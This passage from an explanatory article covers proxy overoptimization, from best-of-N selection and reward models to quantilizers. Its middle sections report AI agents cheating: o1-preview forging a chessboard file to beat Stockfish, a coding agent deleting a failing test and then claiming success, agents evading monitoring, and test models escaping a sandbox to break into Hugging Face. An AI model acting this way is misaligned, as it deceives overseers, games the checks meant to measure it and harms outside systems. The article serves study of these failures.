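In the other example, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when true value is small. True value can't go below zero and averages 1 across all candidates. With one choice of parameters, it averages about 0.0025 among candidates that score above 20, so choosing the highest scores selects candidates with nearly the lowest possible true value.

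### How far selection moves the model

Researchers often measure the strength of selection by how far it shifts a model's answers away from the base distribution, the model's own unselected output. Let u be the fraction of the model's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a random answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the winner among N, its probability density is Nu^(N−1), which is highest at the top of the ranking. Putting this density into the formula for the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives

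log N − (N − 1)/N,

where log is the natural logarithm. The result is 0 for N = 1, 1.4 for N = 10, 3.6 for N = 100 and 8.2 for N = 10,000.

The formula is exact if no two answers tie, and in general it is an upper bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists similar bounds for other measures of divergence. If a model has only two equally likely answers, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, however large N is. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with the exact divergence in examples like this, where the divergence levels off while the formula keeps rising.

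The density Nu^(N−1) is never above N, so best-of-N makes any answer at most N times as likely. If the model would write a certain answer once in a billion attempts, best-of-100 returns it at most once in ten million. Taking the argmax over everything the model could write has no such limit.

But a modest divergence doesn't guarantee a good result. In the example with dangerous answers, the divergence is 2.8 at the best value of N and only 5.9 at N = 1,000, where the average true value is −2.32.

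### Reward models under selection

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using language models from the GPT-3 series. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as the true value. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its preference labels and used each proxy to pick the best of N answers.

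As N grew, the gold score of the chosen answer rose and then fell, although the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score closely followed

d(α − βd),

which peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The constant β, which controls the decline, was smaller for larger proxies.

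Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors can't explain the decline. They attribute most of it to answers unlike the ones the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where extra length helps. The networks in offline Q-learning similarly extended a trend, wrongly, from recorded motor commands to much stronger ones.

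The best N depends on how much the scorer has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, tried values of N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached.

The peak rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, 500 times as many comparisons would increase the gain by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the experiments are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula.

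Aouad and colleagues also derived a theoretical limit. If true values have standard deviation σ, the average gain over an unselected answer is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the term for the data, stronger selection can't raise the limit any further, and it may do harm by exploiting the scorer's errors. Because K is close to log N for best-of-N, a developer with more relevant comparisons can usefully draw more candidates.

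The proof treats the true values of different answers as independent, so a comparison provides no information about answers outside it. Real reward models generalize from one answer to another, so the experiments are needed to support the theory. Like the 2022 experiments, these experiments used a gold model in place of human judges, so neither set measures the gold model's own errors about what people want.

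### A robot with a faulty simulator

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced known kinds of errors into a scorer and measured how a simulated robot then behaved. The robot runs on a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Its tasks include placing an apple on a plate and handing over a soda can, while avoiding nearby obstacles and simulated human hands.

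Each time the robot plans, the model proposes N short sequences of actions. A verifier simulates the next five steps of each sequence and scores them, giving equal weight to safety and task progress. The robot carries out five steps of the highest-scoring sequence and then plans again, for up to 200 steps per episode.

Khattar and colleagues compared a perfect verifier, which simulated the world exactly, with three faulty ones. One had random errors in the predicted positions of objects, with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters in each direction. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The faults affected only the scoring, and the robot always acted in the correct simulation.

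The experiment used 60 cases, run ten times each, with N at 1, 5, 10, 30, 50 and 75. An episode counts as a safe completion if the robot finishes the task without breaking any safety constraint.

| Verifier | N | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Errors in object positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
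| Arm responds too strongly | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |

Averaged over the three faulty verifiers, safe completion rose from 43.8% to 47.0%, so selection seems to have helped overall, though about half as much as with a perfect verifier. Even with the perfect verifier, safe completion improved little after N = 5, perhaps because the verifier looked only five steps ahead.

The faulty verifiers also overestimated the reward of the actions they selected. With errors in object positions and N = 75, the selected actions had an average predicted reward of 0.190, but averaged only 0.020 in the correct simulation. This is the optimizer's curse with a scorer whose errors are much larger than the differences it is supposed to detect.

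Results got worse in some groups of tasks as N increased. When the arm in the verifier responded too strongly, safe completion in the hardest tasks near simulated people fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. For the soda can, errors in object positions reduced safe completion from 50% at N = 5 to 10% at N = 75. When the arm responded too weakly, violations in a task with a banana rose from 40% at N = 5 to 80% at N = 50.

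Khattar and colleagues picked these groups after seeing the results to illustrate the effect, so the groups do not show how common it is. The results for individual tasks also rest on only ten episodes per value of N. When the researchers increased the runs per case to 18, the decline near simulated people remained, from 77% to 64%, but a similar decline in an obstacle-avoidance group weakened.

A separate analysis by Khattar and colleagues provides more direct evidence of how the verifier fails. For 40 of the cases, they took decisions recorded with 75 candidates and with errors in object positions, and repeated the selection using only the first N candidates. This time they discarded every candidate that the verifier predicted to be unsafe and chose the one with the most task progress from the rest. The number of decisions where the chosen candidate was unsafe and the verifier had missed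 it rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75.

This comparison uses the same situations and the same lists of candidates, so it isolates the effect of N better than separate episodes would. The match is imperfect because the count for N = 5 omits 268 decisions in which none of the first five candidates looked safe. All of those decisions had an apparently safe candidate by N = 50, so some of the increase could come from them.

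With more candidates, unsafe choices that the verifier misses can become more common even if the total number of violations falls. A larger pool is more likely to contain an alternative to an action that the verifier correctly flags as unsafe, but also more likely to contain an unsafe action that the verifier misclassifies as safe. Discarding the candidates with predicted violations can't remove these misclassified actions.

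### Choosing less sharply

Soft selection reduces the influence of the highest score by drawing a candidate at random, with probability proportional to e^(βU), instead of always taking the top one. Marklund and colleagues apply the same weighting to policies. As β grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

In the robot experiments with N = 75, soft selection with β = 16 raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% for the verifier whose arm responded too weakly. For the arm that responded too strongly, β = 8 raised it from 47.8% to 52.2%. Violations fell in both cases. With errors in object positions, soft selection reached only 45.8% safe completion at best, compared with 44.5% for taking the top score. Very soft selection lost most of the benefit of the verifier.

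Khattar and colleagues tried four values of β, and the best value differed between verifiers. Reporting the best of four results creates a small optimizer's curse of its own, because part of the apparent advantage may be luck. A developer would also have to choose β before knowing which kind of error the verifier makes.

Soft selection works best when the top candidate is only slightly overrated and others have similar scores, and it helps less against a large error. Suppose the earlier example has one dangerous answer among 1,000. With β = 1, its score of 10 gives it about an 89% chance of selection. With β = 0.5, the chance drops to about 10%, but the ordinary answers chosen then have an average true value of only 0.5, and including the dangerous answer brings the overall average slightly below zero.

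Khattar and colleagues also tried changing the weights on safety and progress. Weights fitted to correct scores improved results on the hardest tasks near people but lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% across cases where the arm responded too weakly. For errors in object positions, the fitting gave safety a weight of zero, and safe completion and violations both increased.

### Penalizing unfamiliar candidates

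When the scorer is less reliable for unfamiliar answers, subtracting a penalty for unfamiliarity can improve the ranking. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) develop such a penalty for language models in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer, using only typical answers from the language model. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unlike its training data, so they use its error as a measure of unfamiliarity. The new score is

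U − λ × (prediction error),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training the network requires no human labels.

They tested the method on questions with known correct answers, sampling up to 512 answers per question from a language model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best N and then at N = 512.

| Test | Reward model only | Reward model with penalty | Penalty only |
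|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard, mixed reasoning | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty made large values of N much less harmful, even on the last two tests, which the small network had not seen in training. But on those two tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked better than combining reward with familiarity (last column). This is a reason for caution about the size of the benefit, because the reward model was such a poor guide there that almost any method that reduced its influence might have helped.

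Yu and colleagues prefer penalizing individual answers for unfamiliarity to keeping the whole distribution of chosen answers close to the model's usual output. They object that the second approach treats every unusual answer alike, including unusually good ones. But a penalty for unfamiliarity can also discourage good answers, and it does not catch wrong answers that look familiar. The dangerous answers in the earlier example were fluent and confident, so they might escape the penalty.

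### Tuning N

The most direct remedy is to stop adding candidates before true value starts to fall. Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, that estimates the best N from a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true values. It can also set β for soft selection. In the example with dangerous answers, its target N would be about 45.

Their method relies on a theorem that true value has at most one turning point as N grows. It could rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state this for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but that is too general. Suppose an answer is good if it scores in the bottom 90% or between the 99th and 99.99th percentiles, and bad otherwise. The probability that the winner is good is

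0.9^N + 0.9999^N − 0.99^N.

The probability is 91% for N = 1, 30% for N = 30, 90% for N = 1,000 and almost zero for N = 100,000, so it falls, rises and falls again. The pattern is artificial, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang also found signs of a second rise in a numerical calculation with log-normal errors. A developer who finds a peak therefore can't assume it is the only one unless they know something about how true value depends on the score.

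Tuning also requires enough true values to detect rare failures. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a labeled sample of 500 answers has a 61% chance of containing no dangerous ones. The best N can change when the developer replaces the language model or the scorer.

### When best-of-N is optimal

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to the best possible method for maximizing the win rate, a common goal. The win rate is the probability that the chosen answer is truly better than a random answer from the original model, with a tie counting as half a win.

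With a perfect scorer, the answer chosen by best-of-N beats a new answer from the same model with probability N/(N + 1), because it loses only if the new answer is the best of all N + 1. This win rate is already 91% for N = 10 and 99% for N = 100, so a developer who cares about the win rate gains little from a very large N, even before considering the scorer's errors.

Let ε be the probability that the scorer ranks two typical answers in the wrong order, with a smaller penalty when it disagrees about a tie. Sriraman and Block compare best-of-N with any fixed alternative policy and bound how much lower its win rate can be. Apart from constants, the bound is the sum of two terms. One is

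N × ε × log(1/ε),

which grows because selection can make an answer up to N times as likely, including answers that the scorer misjudges. The other term measures how much of the alternative policy's behavior N draws from the model can't reproduce, and it shrinks as N grows. The best N balances the two.

They also prove that no method using only samples from the model and scores from the reward model can beat best-of-N by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. Audrey Huang and colleagues had shown in 2025 that best-of-N can be suboptimal for average true reward. The results are compatible because they are based on different goals and different measures of the reward model's errors.

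Sriraman and Block argue for the win rate on the grounds that people usually compare answers rather than score them, so an average of true reward may mean little. This is reasonable for a chatbot whose worst answer is merely unhelpful, but less convincing for a robot working near people's hands, because a win rate counts a collision as one loss, the same as a slightly clumsy movement. An average can weight the collision by the damage it does.

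Even for the win rate, the guarantee depends on tuning N, and selection still exploits the scorer's errors when N is too large. Sriraman and Block propose a variant with a separate limit M. It draws N candidates, keeps the top 1/M of them and picks one of those at random. This is nearly a quantilizer, a type of agent designed to avoid extreme choices. The harmful term in the bound is now proportional to M × ε, so drawing more candidates no longer increases it.

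In the example with one dangerous answer per 1,000, setting M to 50 means choosing at random from the top 2%. When N is very large, about 5% of that group is dangerous, so the method picks a dangerous answer at about that rate, and drawing more candidates doesn't change it. The average true value is about 1.39, slightly above best-of-N's peak of 1.27. Soft selection did badly here because it gave so much weight to a score of 10, whereas choosing by rank gives the dangerous answer no more weight than any other answer in the top 2%.

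## Chess-playing agents that could also edit files

In best-of-N, every candidate is an answer of the kind the developer asked for. An agent with a shell, or command line, can type commands to run programs and to read, change and delete files, so it has a much wider choice, including actions its task doesn't require. In February 2025 Palisade Research, a California group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* ("specification gaming" is another name for reward hacking). In its experiment, language models had to win a chess game through a shell, and some of them changed the file that stored the position instead of playing better moves.

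### A game against Stockfish

The models played Black against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines in the world and far too strong for any of them. Palisade gave them shell access so that they could enter their moves (Fortune, 2025). Each model also had a scratchpad, a text box for reasoning before acting. Palisade tested seven models in January and February 2025, with hundreds of trials for each (TIME, 2025).

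In one game, OpenAI's o1-preview was losing when it wrote in its scratchpad that the task was to beat a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then edited the file that recorded where the pieces stood, and its opponent, Stockfish, resigned. According to Klein's *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, Stockfish resigned whenever it evaluated its position as 500 centipawns (five pawns) behind, so a forged position was enough to end the game. In other runs, o1-preview used a second copy of Stockfish to choose moves or replaced the opponent with a different program.

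In the first published results, o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. The other five models did not try unless the researchers gave them hints. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) gives the figures from Palisade's revised paper of August 2025. OpenAI's newer o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs and never won normally. o1-preview hacked it in 36% of 123 runs, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

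The results are uncertain for reasons beyond sampling error. The judges who classified the runs disagreed on up to a quarter of them. Palisade also left out preliminary tests in which o1-preview cheated more often, because the rate later dropped, possibly after OpenAI changed the model. Two other OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini, made no attempts to cheat, but an unusual number of their runs broke down for technical reasons. Ward points out that nobody can tell whether the models declined to cheat or never got far enough to try.

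### What the wording told the agents

Agents cheated more often when the prompt described Stockfish as "powerful". Another Palisade prompt, called "spooky", described the engine as exceptionally strong and immune to confusion. With this prompt, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from almost never cheating to cheating more than two-thirds of the time, although their available actions had not changed.

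Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) later repeated another group's chess test in *CheatBench*, a benchmark of cheating by AI agents, both with its original prompt and with one sentence of that prompt changed. The agent could reach a working chess engine during the game, and they counted a run as cheating if it asked that engine to search for a move. The original sentence described the test as measuring the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms, while the new one described it as measuring its chess ability "with other players". GPT-6 Astra cheated in 18 of 20 runs with the original sentence and in 3 of 20 with the new one. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 6 runs with the original sentence and in none with the new one.

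Phan and colleagues argue that the original sentence left agents unsure what the researchers expected, since no agent can beat the best engines by its own play. An agent might reasonably conclude that the researchers meant it to use the engine. If so, some of the recorded cheating was a misunderstanding about the intended domain, and the same doubt applies to Palisade's prompt. But o1-preview distinguished between winning and winning fairly in its scratchpad before it edited the file. Phan and colleagues also set up their own chess and Go games, in which the agent starts from a favorable position against another language model and so has a real chance of winning honestly. Cheating rates in these games still ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model.

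Explicit instructions help some models much more than others. When Phan and colleagues added a sentence telling agents to solve the problem themselves and submit their own work, GPT-6 Astra's average score across the benchmark's ten categories fell from 47% to 4%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 75% to 80%. Kouremetis (2026) found in *Every Model Cheats* that detailed prohibitions lowered cheating on a set of security exercises from 33.0% to 8.5%, and that the remaining cheating shifted toward other methods, much as each patch to Schmidhuber's reward left another loophole.

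### Legal moves and shell commands

Suppose a designer had given Palisade's order and meant it. The designer intended the agent to choose among legal chess moves, of which Black has 20 at the start of a game, but the agent could run any shell command. With about 95 printable characters, there are about 3.6 × 10^39 possible commands exactly 20 characters long. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but a few overwrite the board. U is 1 if the game ends in a recorded win for Black and 0 otherwise. V is 1 only if Black also won by playing chess, and 0 otherwise.

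Within the intended domain, U is close to zero for every move. The Elo system, which chess players use to rate their strength, predicts that a player rated D points below an opponent will score on average

1/(1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game, with 1 for a win and ½ for a draw. In a separate test, o3 on its low reasoning setting reached a rating of about 758. If Stockfish's rating is 3,500, the formula gives o3 one point every seven million games. Nobody has checked the formula over so large a gap, but the legal moves are practically tied at zero, and a forged position needs only a slight chance of working to score higher.

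A weaker opponent wouldn't necessarily change which option has the higher score. If honest play won 90% of games and editing the file won 95%, editing would still rank first under U, just as the hose did when it scored 0.02 higher than the buckets.

The test that produced o3's rating used a much narrower interface. Models in *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) could only look at the board, list the legal moves or make a move, and a program rejected any other request. A model lost the game if it failed three times in a row to give a valid action or took ten turns without moving. Against an opponent that moved at random, o3 won 27 of 30 games on its low setting and all 30 on its medium setting. Its rating of 758 came from games against an engine with adjustable strength, and is slightly above the average for human players on a popular chess site.

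The goal in both experiments was to win, but in the second, o3 couldn't edit the board file because the interface had no action for doing so. The opponents and prompts also differed, so the two results aren't a controlled comparison, but those differences don't affect whether o3 could edit the board. As with action masking, good behavior under the restriction is no evidence of how o3 would behave without it.

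Stockfish was also playing to win, and it is far better than o1-preview at finding winning moves. But it searches only legal moves, so it would never overwrite the board however long it ran. It lost to o1-preview because o1-preview could also edit files.

However, an interface that accepts only legal moves would not exclude every method that Palisade recorded. An agent could still consult a second copy of Stockfish, because its moves would all be legal and the interface does not control how the agent chooses them.

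### The oscillator that picked up a radio signal

A search process can find an unintended option without understanding language or computer files. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady frequency. Engineers usually set the frequency with a capacitor, which is hard to fit on a chip when the frequency is low. Layzell wanted a circuit that worked without one.

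The apparatus was a board with ten transistors and a grid of programmable switches that could connect them in any arrangement. A genetic algorithm proposed switch settings, tested each one on the real board, and combined the best to make the next generation. The target frequency was 25,000 cycles per second. For each circuit, the computer took 20 readings over two milliseconds. If a is the average strength of the signal and f is its average frequency, the score for any frequency above 60 was

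a + k × (f_min/f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest readings and k is a constant. The second term is largest for a steady signal at the target frequency. The first rewards any strong output, even noise. Layzell included it because networks of transistors hardly ever oscillate by chance, so the algorithm needed some other difference between early circuits to select on.

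Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, and these signals were stable enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

Layzell had defined the search domain exactly, since every candidate was a setting of known switches, but nobody had listed the physical effects those settings could have in that room. Earlier circuits had worked only while connected to an oscilloscope, and some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Similarly, a designer can define an agent's domain precisely, as "any shell command", and still overlook what one of those commands would do to the game.

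The search would not have produced the radio in a simulator, because a simulated circuit can respond only to influences that the programmer has included. Bird and Layzell consider this a drawback of simulation, since the algorithm had built a new kind of sensor from parts that nobody had provided for that purpose. They argue that constraining the search would make circuits easier to understand but rule out such inventions. They also acknowledge that circuits evolved without these constraints often fail when conditions change.

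### Cheating rates in late 2026

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a reward-hacking test that the security company Gray Swan uses to measure how often current agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

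Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over the scenarios. In early December 2026, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for its GPT-6.2 Sol. Google's models ranged from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%.

A model's cheating rate in one set of scenarios is a poor guide to its rate in another. In CheatBench, where the researchers plant a clue that leads to a forbidden shortcut, DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated at board games but cheated in every episode of five other categories. The rate also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. When Phan and colleagues replaced Meta's own harness with a general-purpose one, Muse Spark 1.3's average cheating rate rose from 42% to 97%.

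Both benchmarks use artificial tasks. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for real work. About 2% of sessions had severe cases of agents misrepresenting success, and about 2%, possibly including some of the same sessions, had severe cases of agents evading monitoring. In one session, an agent that was supposed to convert software tests to a new format deleted a failing test, then reported that it had converted the tests. Other agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests, then disabled them anyway.

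Deleting a failing test resembles editing the chessboard. If U is 1 when every remaining test passes, an agent can raise U by repairing the program or by removing the test. Unlike the chess agents, this agent had the job of editing test files, so the designer couldn't simply have blocked its access to them.

### Why agents with the same options behave differently

Each of these agents is a language model that writes a command piece by piece, drawing each piece from probabilities shaped by its training. It never compares the result with every other command it could have written. Palisade's results fit this description better than they fit maximization. Given the same instructions, o1-preview tried to cheat in some runs but not in others, whereas a maximizer with fixed estimates would vary only between actions it rated equally best. Most of o1-preview's attempts also failed. Klein reproduces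 one position that agents wrote into the file, in which White's king can capture Black's queen, leaving a draw. If Palisade's paper prints the position correctly, the agents wrote in a drawn position when many winning ones were available.

An agent with a wide domain can therefore cheat, and its training affects how likely it is to do so. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested the effect of training on four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, the second model was a version of the first with further training that included reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Across a set of tasks with exploitable scoring, the second model cheated more often in every pair, by a relative 32% to 170%.

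Some of that increase reflects ability, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. But training can also reduce cheating. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, which found cheating in every model it tested, attributes the differences between models partly to training methods, including alignment training, and not just to capability. Gray Swan's low figures for GPT-6.2 Astra also show that a highly capable agent need not cheat often.

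Agents also differ in which options they find. On matched tasks in CheatBench, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer models did, and they cheated less often after finding one. The first difference is in the searched domain, and the second is in what the agent does with an option it has found.

An agent can also learn from other agents about an option it hadn't considered. In the experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. The example may have given them the idea or suggested that cheating was allowed. Apparent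 permission can't be the whole explanation, because most agents also copied a cheat that was labeled as rejected.

### What a narrower interface costs

Limiting an agent to legal moves also removes useful things it could do with a shell. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes two games that GPT-5.6 Sol played as Black against Stockfish at level 8 on a scale from 0 to 20. In the first, the model chose each move itself, gave away a pawn and lost. In the second, it let a chess engine it had written earlier and saved in its tool library choose every move, and won by checkmate on move 42. Two games can't measure how much code access adds, but the model couldn't have written the engine using only the three actions in LLM CHESS.

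The designer should regret losing this option if the goal is a program that wins at chess, but not if the goal is to measure how well a model plays unaided, because the homemade engine would then count as cheating.

A designer who wants the agent to be able to use a chess engine but not forge the board position can keep the agent's shell access and run the game on a separate computer that accepts only legal moves. The agent can still write and run programs on its own machine, but it has no direct way to change the official position, and altering its own copy of the board doesn't affect the result.

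Removing commands from the shell one at a time is less reliable, because many commands can do what others do. If the designer forbids the text editor but permits Python, the agent can write a three-line program that opens the board file and replaces its contents. The available domain includes everything the agent can bring about by combining permitted actions, so a sequence of allowed actions may have the same effect as an excluded one. In CheatBench's board games, Phan and colleagues disabled the shell but left tools for reading files and sending requests to other programs. These were enough for an agent to find the address of a chess engine and request moves from it. The researchers left this route available on purpose, and Grok 4.7 used it or tried to in every episode.

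In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on a benchmark of security exercises, with some safeguards deliberately switched off, in a sandbox meant to isolate them from outside systems. The models needed to install software, so the sandbox gave them access to a server that supplied software packages. According to Ward, they escaped through a previously unknown flaw in that server and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face believes they were looking for answers to the benchmark. Cutting off the package server would have closed that route, but it would also have limited the models to software that was already installed.

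## Quantilizers: sampling from good actions instead of taking the best

Closing off a server or a file protects against an agent only if somebody has noticed the danger. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design called a quantilizer, which limits the damage from harmful options nobody has noticed. The system draws at random from a group of high-scoring actions instead of taking the one with the highest score.

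### Among the top 1% of what a source would do

A quantilizer is defined by a proxy score U, a base distribution B and a fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests that B could give the probability that a person would take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by U and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together have probability q under B. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to their probabilities under B. When q is 100%, it imitates B. As q shrinks toward zero, it becomes a maximizer over the actions B can produce.

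Often only part of the last action's probability fits within q. Suppose B gives the best action a probability of 0.4% and the second best 2%. If q is 1%, the quantilizer uses all of the best action's probability and 0.6 percentage points of the second's, so it picks the best action 40% of the time and the second best 60% of the time.

If a maximizer chooses a, no action in the domain scores higher, whereas if a quantilizer chooses a, a fresh draw from B has at most probability q of scoring higher. The quantilizer claim doesn't cover actions that B would never produce. It is also much easier to check than an argmax. If a is in the top 1%, about ten or fewer of 1,000 fresh draws should beat it, but no number of draws can prove that nothing beats it.

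### The bound on expected cost

Let B(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and P(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer keeps a slice of B with total probability q and scales it up to 1, which multiplies the probability of each action in the slice by 1/q. Every other action gets zero, and an action that fits only partly gets something in between. So for every action,

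P(a) ≤ B(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the cost of action a, meaning any harm that U leaves out, and assume it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

average cost under P ≤ (1/q) × average cost under B.

A quantilizer with q = 10% therefore does at most ten times as much harm on average as its source, and one with q = 1% at most 100 times as much. The proof requires only that c is never negative. Multiplying by a negative c would reverse the inequality, so the bound limits harms but doesn't guarantee that any hidden benefits are preserved.

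Suppose one action has a probability of one in 10,000 under B and does a million dollars of damage, while all the others are harmless. Imitating B costs $100 on average. A quantilizer with q = 1% picks the harmful action at most 1% of the time, so its average cost is at most $10,000. The average cost is exactly $10,000 if the harmful action ranks in the top 1%, and zero otherwise. A maximizer that ranks the harmful action first always takes it and does a million dollars of damage.

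*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is probably fine, even though nobody has inspected any of the apples. Someone who searches the heap for the most extreme apple by some imperfect standard might pick the rotten one every time.

### Why no other rule does better

If the designer knew c, there would be no need for random draws, since the system could subtract c from U and maximize the result. The quantilizer is the best possible rule for a designer who knows nothing about c except that it is never negative and who wants a guarantee that holds regardless:

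∀c ≥ 0: average cost under P ≤ (1/q) × average cost under B.

If a rule has P(a) > B(a)/q for some action a, the guarantee fails for the cost function that puts all the harm on a. So every rule with this guarantee must have P(a) ≤ B(a)/q for every action. The rule with the highest average U under this cap is a quantilizer, which gives the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then does the same for the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

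In this sense a quantilizer still maximizes U, but it chooses among capped probability distributions instead of single actions. The exponential weighting in Goldilocks' Law also caps how much more likely an action can become, but for the same cap its average U is never higher than the quantilizer's. Subtracting a penalty for unusual actions and then maximizing provides no fixed cap, because the system still picks a single action, and if that action had a probability of one in a million under B, it becomes a million times as likely.

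A quantilizer keeps the very top of the ranking, even though overrated actions tend to be there. When the cost is completely unknown, the harm could just as well lie in the next slice down, so discarding the top would lower U without improving the guarantee. If the designer has reason to think that the errors get rapidly worse toward the top, discarding both the top and the bottom of the ranking can be the better rule.

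Other rules work better under other assumptions about the hidden effects. If no action can do more than a small, known amount of hidden damage, a maximizer loses at most that amount and quantilizing is needlessly cautious. If ordinary actions have huge hidden effects, both good and bad, that cancel out on average, a quantilizer may keep the actions with bad effects and drop those with good ones. Only q = 100%, which is imitation, is sure to preserve the balance. Taylor raised the possibility of such effects, since small everyday choices may have large, unforeseen consequences much later.

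### Choosing q

The cauldron shows what happens as q changes. Suppose that out of every 10,000 people asked to fill it, 7,000 carry buckets and check the level, 2,000 carry ten buckets without checking, 999 wait for rain, and one leaves a hose running overnight. With the scores from the earlier table, the averages are:

| q | Probability of the hose | Average U | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01% | 0.899 | 0.858 |
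| 50% | 0.02% | 0.970 | 0.968 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.970 | 0.961 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.970 | 0.875 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.972 | 0.022 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 0.990 | −8.51 |

Some selection helps a lot here. But as q falls from 50% to 0.1%, average U rises by only 0.002 while nearly all of the true value is lost, and a designer who can see only U can't detect the loss. Demski and Garrabrant describe this setting as a knob that seems to improve performance as someone turns it, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

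They suggest choosing the fraction q based on how much risk is acceptable. If U overestimates V by k on average across the base distribution, a quantilizer's average overestimate is at most k/q, so setting q to k/r limits it to r. In the cauldron example, k is about 0.041, nearly all of it from the unchecked buckets. At q = 10%, the guaranteed average V is only 0.970 − 0.41 = 0.56, though the actual average is 0.961. The guaranteed average is highest at q = 70%, where it is 0.911, but the quantilizer there does little more than drop the rain and the unchecked buckets.

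Estimating k is hard when the harm is rare and severe, because a sample may contain no cases of it. Tuning N is hard for the same reason.

A small q doesn't help if the harm is already common in the base distribution. If 2% of people ran a hose overnight, the top 1% would contain nothing else, and a quantilizer with q = 1% would flood the workshop as reliably as a maximizer. The bound still holds, but it only limits the probability of the hose to 100 times 2%, or 200%, which rules nothing out.

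### Where the base distribution comes from

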